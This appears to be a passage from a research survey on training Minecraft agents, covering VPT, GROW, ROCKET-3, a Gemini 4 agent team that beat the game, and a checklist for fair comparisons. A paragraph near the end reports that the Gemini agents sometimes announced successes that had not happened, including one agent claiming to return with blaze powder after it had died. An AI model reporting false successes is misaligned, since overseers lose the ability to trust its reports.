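Long tasks need a measure of partial success even when code can check the result, because otherwise every weak agent scores zero. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) counts milestones, which agents do not have to reach in a strict order. Mining a diamond from scratch has 10 milestones, such as making a furnace, and killing the Ender dragon adds another 14. For a shelter, a researcher could count collected planks, but the quality of the walls would still need a judge.

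### Agents that learn without a VLM reward

A VLM reward also has to justify itself against agents that do not use one. These agents have very different advantages:

| Agent | Training | Information while playing | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLM-AR3L | Reinforcement learning on a VLM's comparisons, no demonstrations | Screen | Simplified movement, camera and mouse actions |
| VPT | Imitation of about 70,000 hours of online video | Screen | Keyboard and mouse |
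| GROW | Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the simulator's success checks | Screen and instruction | Keyboard and mouse |
| ROCKET-3 | Imitation, then reinforcement learning on changes to the target that the simulator detects | Screen and a picture that marks the target | Keyboard and mouse |
| Gemini 4 team | None for this task | Exact game data in text | Programs |

Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022) learns by imitating online videos. Because these videos don't show which keys the player pressed, VPT first trains a separate model on recordings that include key presses, then uses that model to infer the actions in the online videos. VPT can make diamond tools, which is far beyond the four common test tasks, but it is much weaker at doing a specific thing on request. On the MCU tasks, it succeeded 6.0% of the time at finding and mining blocks, 0.8% at crafting and smelting, and 3.6% at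 combat.

*GROW* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) first trained a VLM with 7 billion parameters to imitate 3 million examples of what to do in a given situation. It then used reinforcement learning on only eight tasks, including mining a birch log, smelting gold and killing a skeleton. The reward was 1 if the simulator confirmed success and 0 otherwise, with no dense reward.

GROW spreads this result over the steps of the episode. A step k steps before the end of a successful episode gets a value of γᵏ, and every step in a failed episode gets 0. GROW then normalizes these values by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation over a group of attempts at the same task. Before normalization, a step 50 steps before success gets a value of 0.78 with γ = 0.995 but only 0.005 with γ = 0.9, so with the lower setting the agent learns almost nothing about its early decisions. On crafting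 and smelting, the final success rate was 68.4% with γ = 0.995 and 34.9% with γ = 0.9.

The eight training tasks also improved the agent's performance on hundreds of others:

| Tasks not used in reinforcement learning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and mining blocks | 41.9% | 59.2% |
| Crafting and smelting | 21.3% | 68.2% |
| Combat | 19.8% | 47.5% |

GROW also helped the agent search for targets it couldn't see, which similarity rewards can't guide. When a witch started out of sight, the agent found and killed it in 50% of attempts, while the two agents trained only by imitation always failed. A success reward credits the whole search after the agent succeeds, so the agent can learn to search as long as it sometimes succeeds.

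In *Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents*, Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025) generated about 100,000 tasks by placing the agent and a target at random positions, photographing the target from another angle and marking it in the picture. Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate of their agent, ROCKET-3, from 7% to 28%. Its success rate in archery rose from less than 1% to 28%.

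In that paper, agents without imitation training failed completely, and agents trained without a penalty for moving away from the original policy became unstable and got worse. These results may help explain why, in the Auto MC-Reward experiments, a sparse reward cut an imitation-trained agent's success at finding diamond ore from 38.9% to 0.5%. Differences in training can make a sparse reward look useless in one paper and excellent in another.

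*Training One Model to Master Cross-Level Agentic Actions via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise applies multi-task reinforcement learning in Minecraft after large-scale pre-training. This approach is now common, but most VLM rewards for Minecraft have not been tested with it. Nobody has trained one copy of an agent like GROW's on the simulator's checks and another on a VLM's verdicts, then compared the two. That comparison would directly measure what an agent loses when code can't check the goal. Without it, GROW's higher numbers are not evidence against VLM rewards, because GROW had millions of demonstrations and the VLM-AR3L agents had none.

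### Gemini 4 agents that beat the game

In October 2026, a team of AI agents completed Minecraft without any reward or training for the task. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general-purpose coding agent one goal, to defeat the Ender dragon. The agents started with nothing in a random world and succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes. They wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. At introductory list prices, the model calls would have cost about $520.

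The agents never saw the screen. They controlled their characters by writing short JavaScript programs for Mineflayer, a public library for Minecraft bots, and read the results as text. Mineflayer gave them their exact position, their inventory and the type of every nearby block, including blocks behind solid rock. This is the kind of privileged state that VLM rewards are meant to do without. A plug-in planned the agents' walking routes, and the world was set to Easy, where monsters do less damage. Faldor and colleagues note that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse is still much harder.

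Two community projects reported killing the Ender Dragon shortly before the Gemini result. One used a single Claude Opus 5 agent with 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, and the other used a known world in Peaceful mode. Each project made a different part of the game easier, so ranking them by time or number of deaths would be unfair. The Gemini result comes from a single run, which shows that the feat is possible but not how often it would succeed.

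These results make training a policy with a VLM reward look unnecessary for anyone who has access to the game's data and a goal like defeating the dragon. They are weaker evidence about goals that need a judge, because the server's log recorded the dragon's defeat and nobody had to decide whether the agents had succeeded. The agents also built shelters along the way, including bunkers two blocks high, which endermen are too tall to enter. But they built them for a purpose they could test, and nobody assessed whether the bunkers were good shelters in other ways.

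Even with exact data, the agents sometimes reported successes that had not happened. One program mistakenly announced a success, and the agent that wrote it corrected the message two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and one second later reported that it was returning with twelve blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction. An agent's report of its own success needs checking, just as a VLM's verdict does.

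### What a comparison should report

Most of the problems in these papers would be easy to spot, and often to avoid, if every comparison included the following:

1. The complete reward, with its formula, scale and weights, any success bonus, and whether success ends the episode.
2. The exact prompts, including the other texts that a contrastive model compares with the goal, and any threshold that turns a score into a success.
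3. Everything the agent and the reward can observe, the agent's controls, and any demonstrations or earlier training.
4. The starting conditions, such as equipment, distance to the target, other animals, difficulty setting and episode length.
5. Results for an untrained agent and for the success reward alone. If the paper claims to beat a hand-written reward, it should describe how much tuning that reward received.
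6. The same learning algorithm and additions, such as self-imitation, for every reward. If a strong rival is missing, a close reproduction is better than none.
7. At least 100 test episodes per agent, at a checkpoint chosen before the test or with separate episodes, and some of them in unfamiliar worlds.
8. The result of every training run. Ten runs are much better than three when runs vary as much as they did for milking. The paper should also state whether a spread is a standard deviation or a standard error.
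9. For creative tasks, a judge that took no part in training, a sample of human judgements and recordings that readers can watch.
10. The number of VLM queries, the computing time and the human work, including labels and demonstrations.
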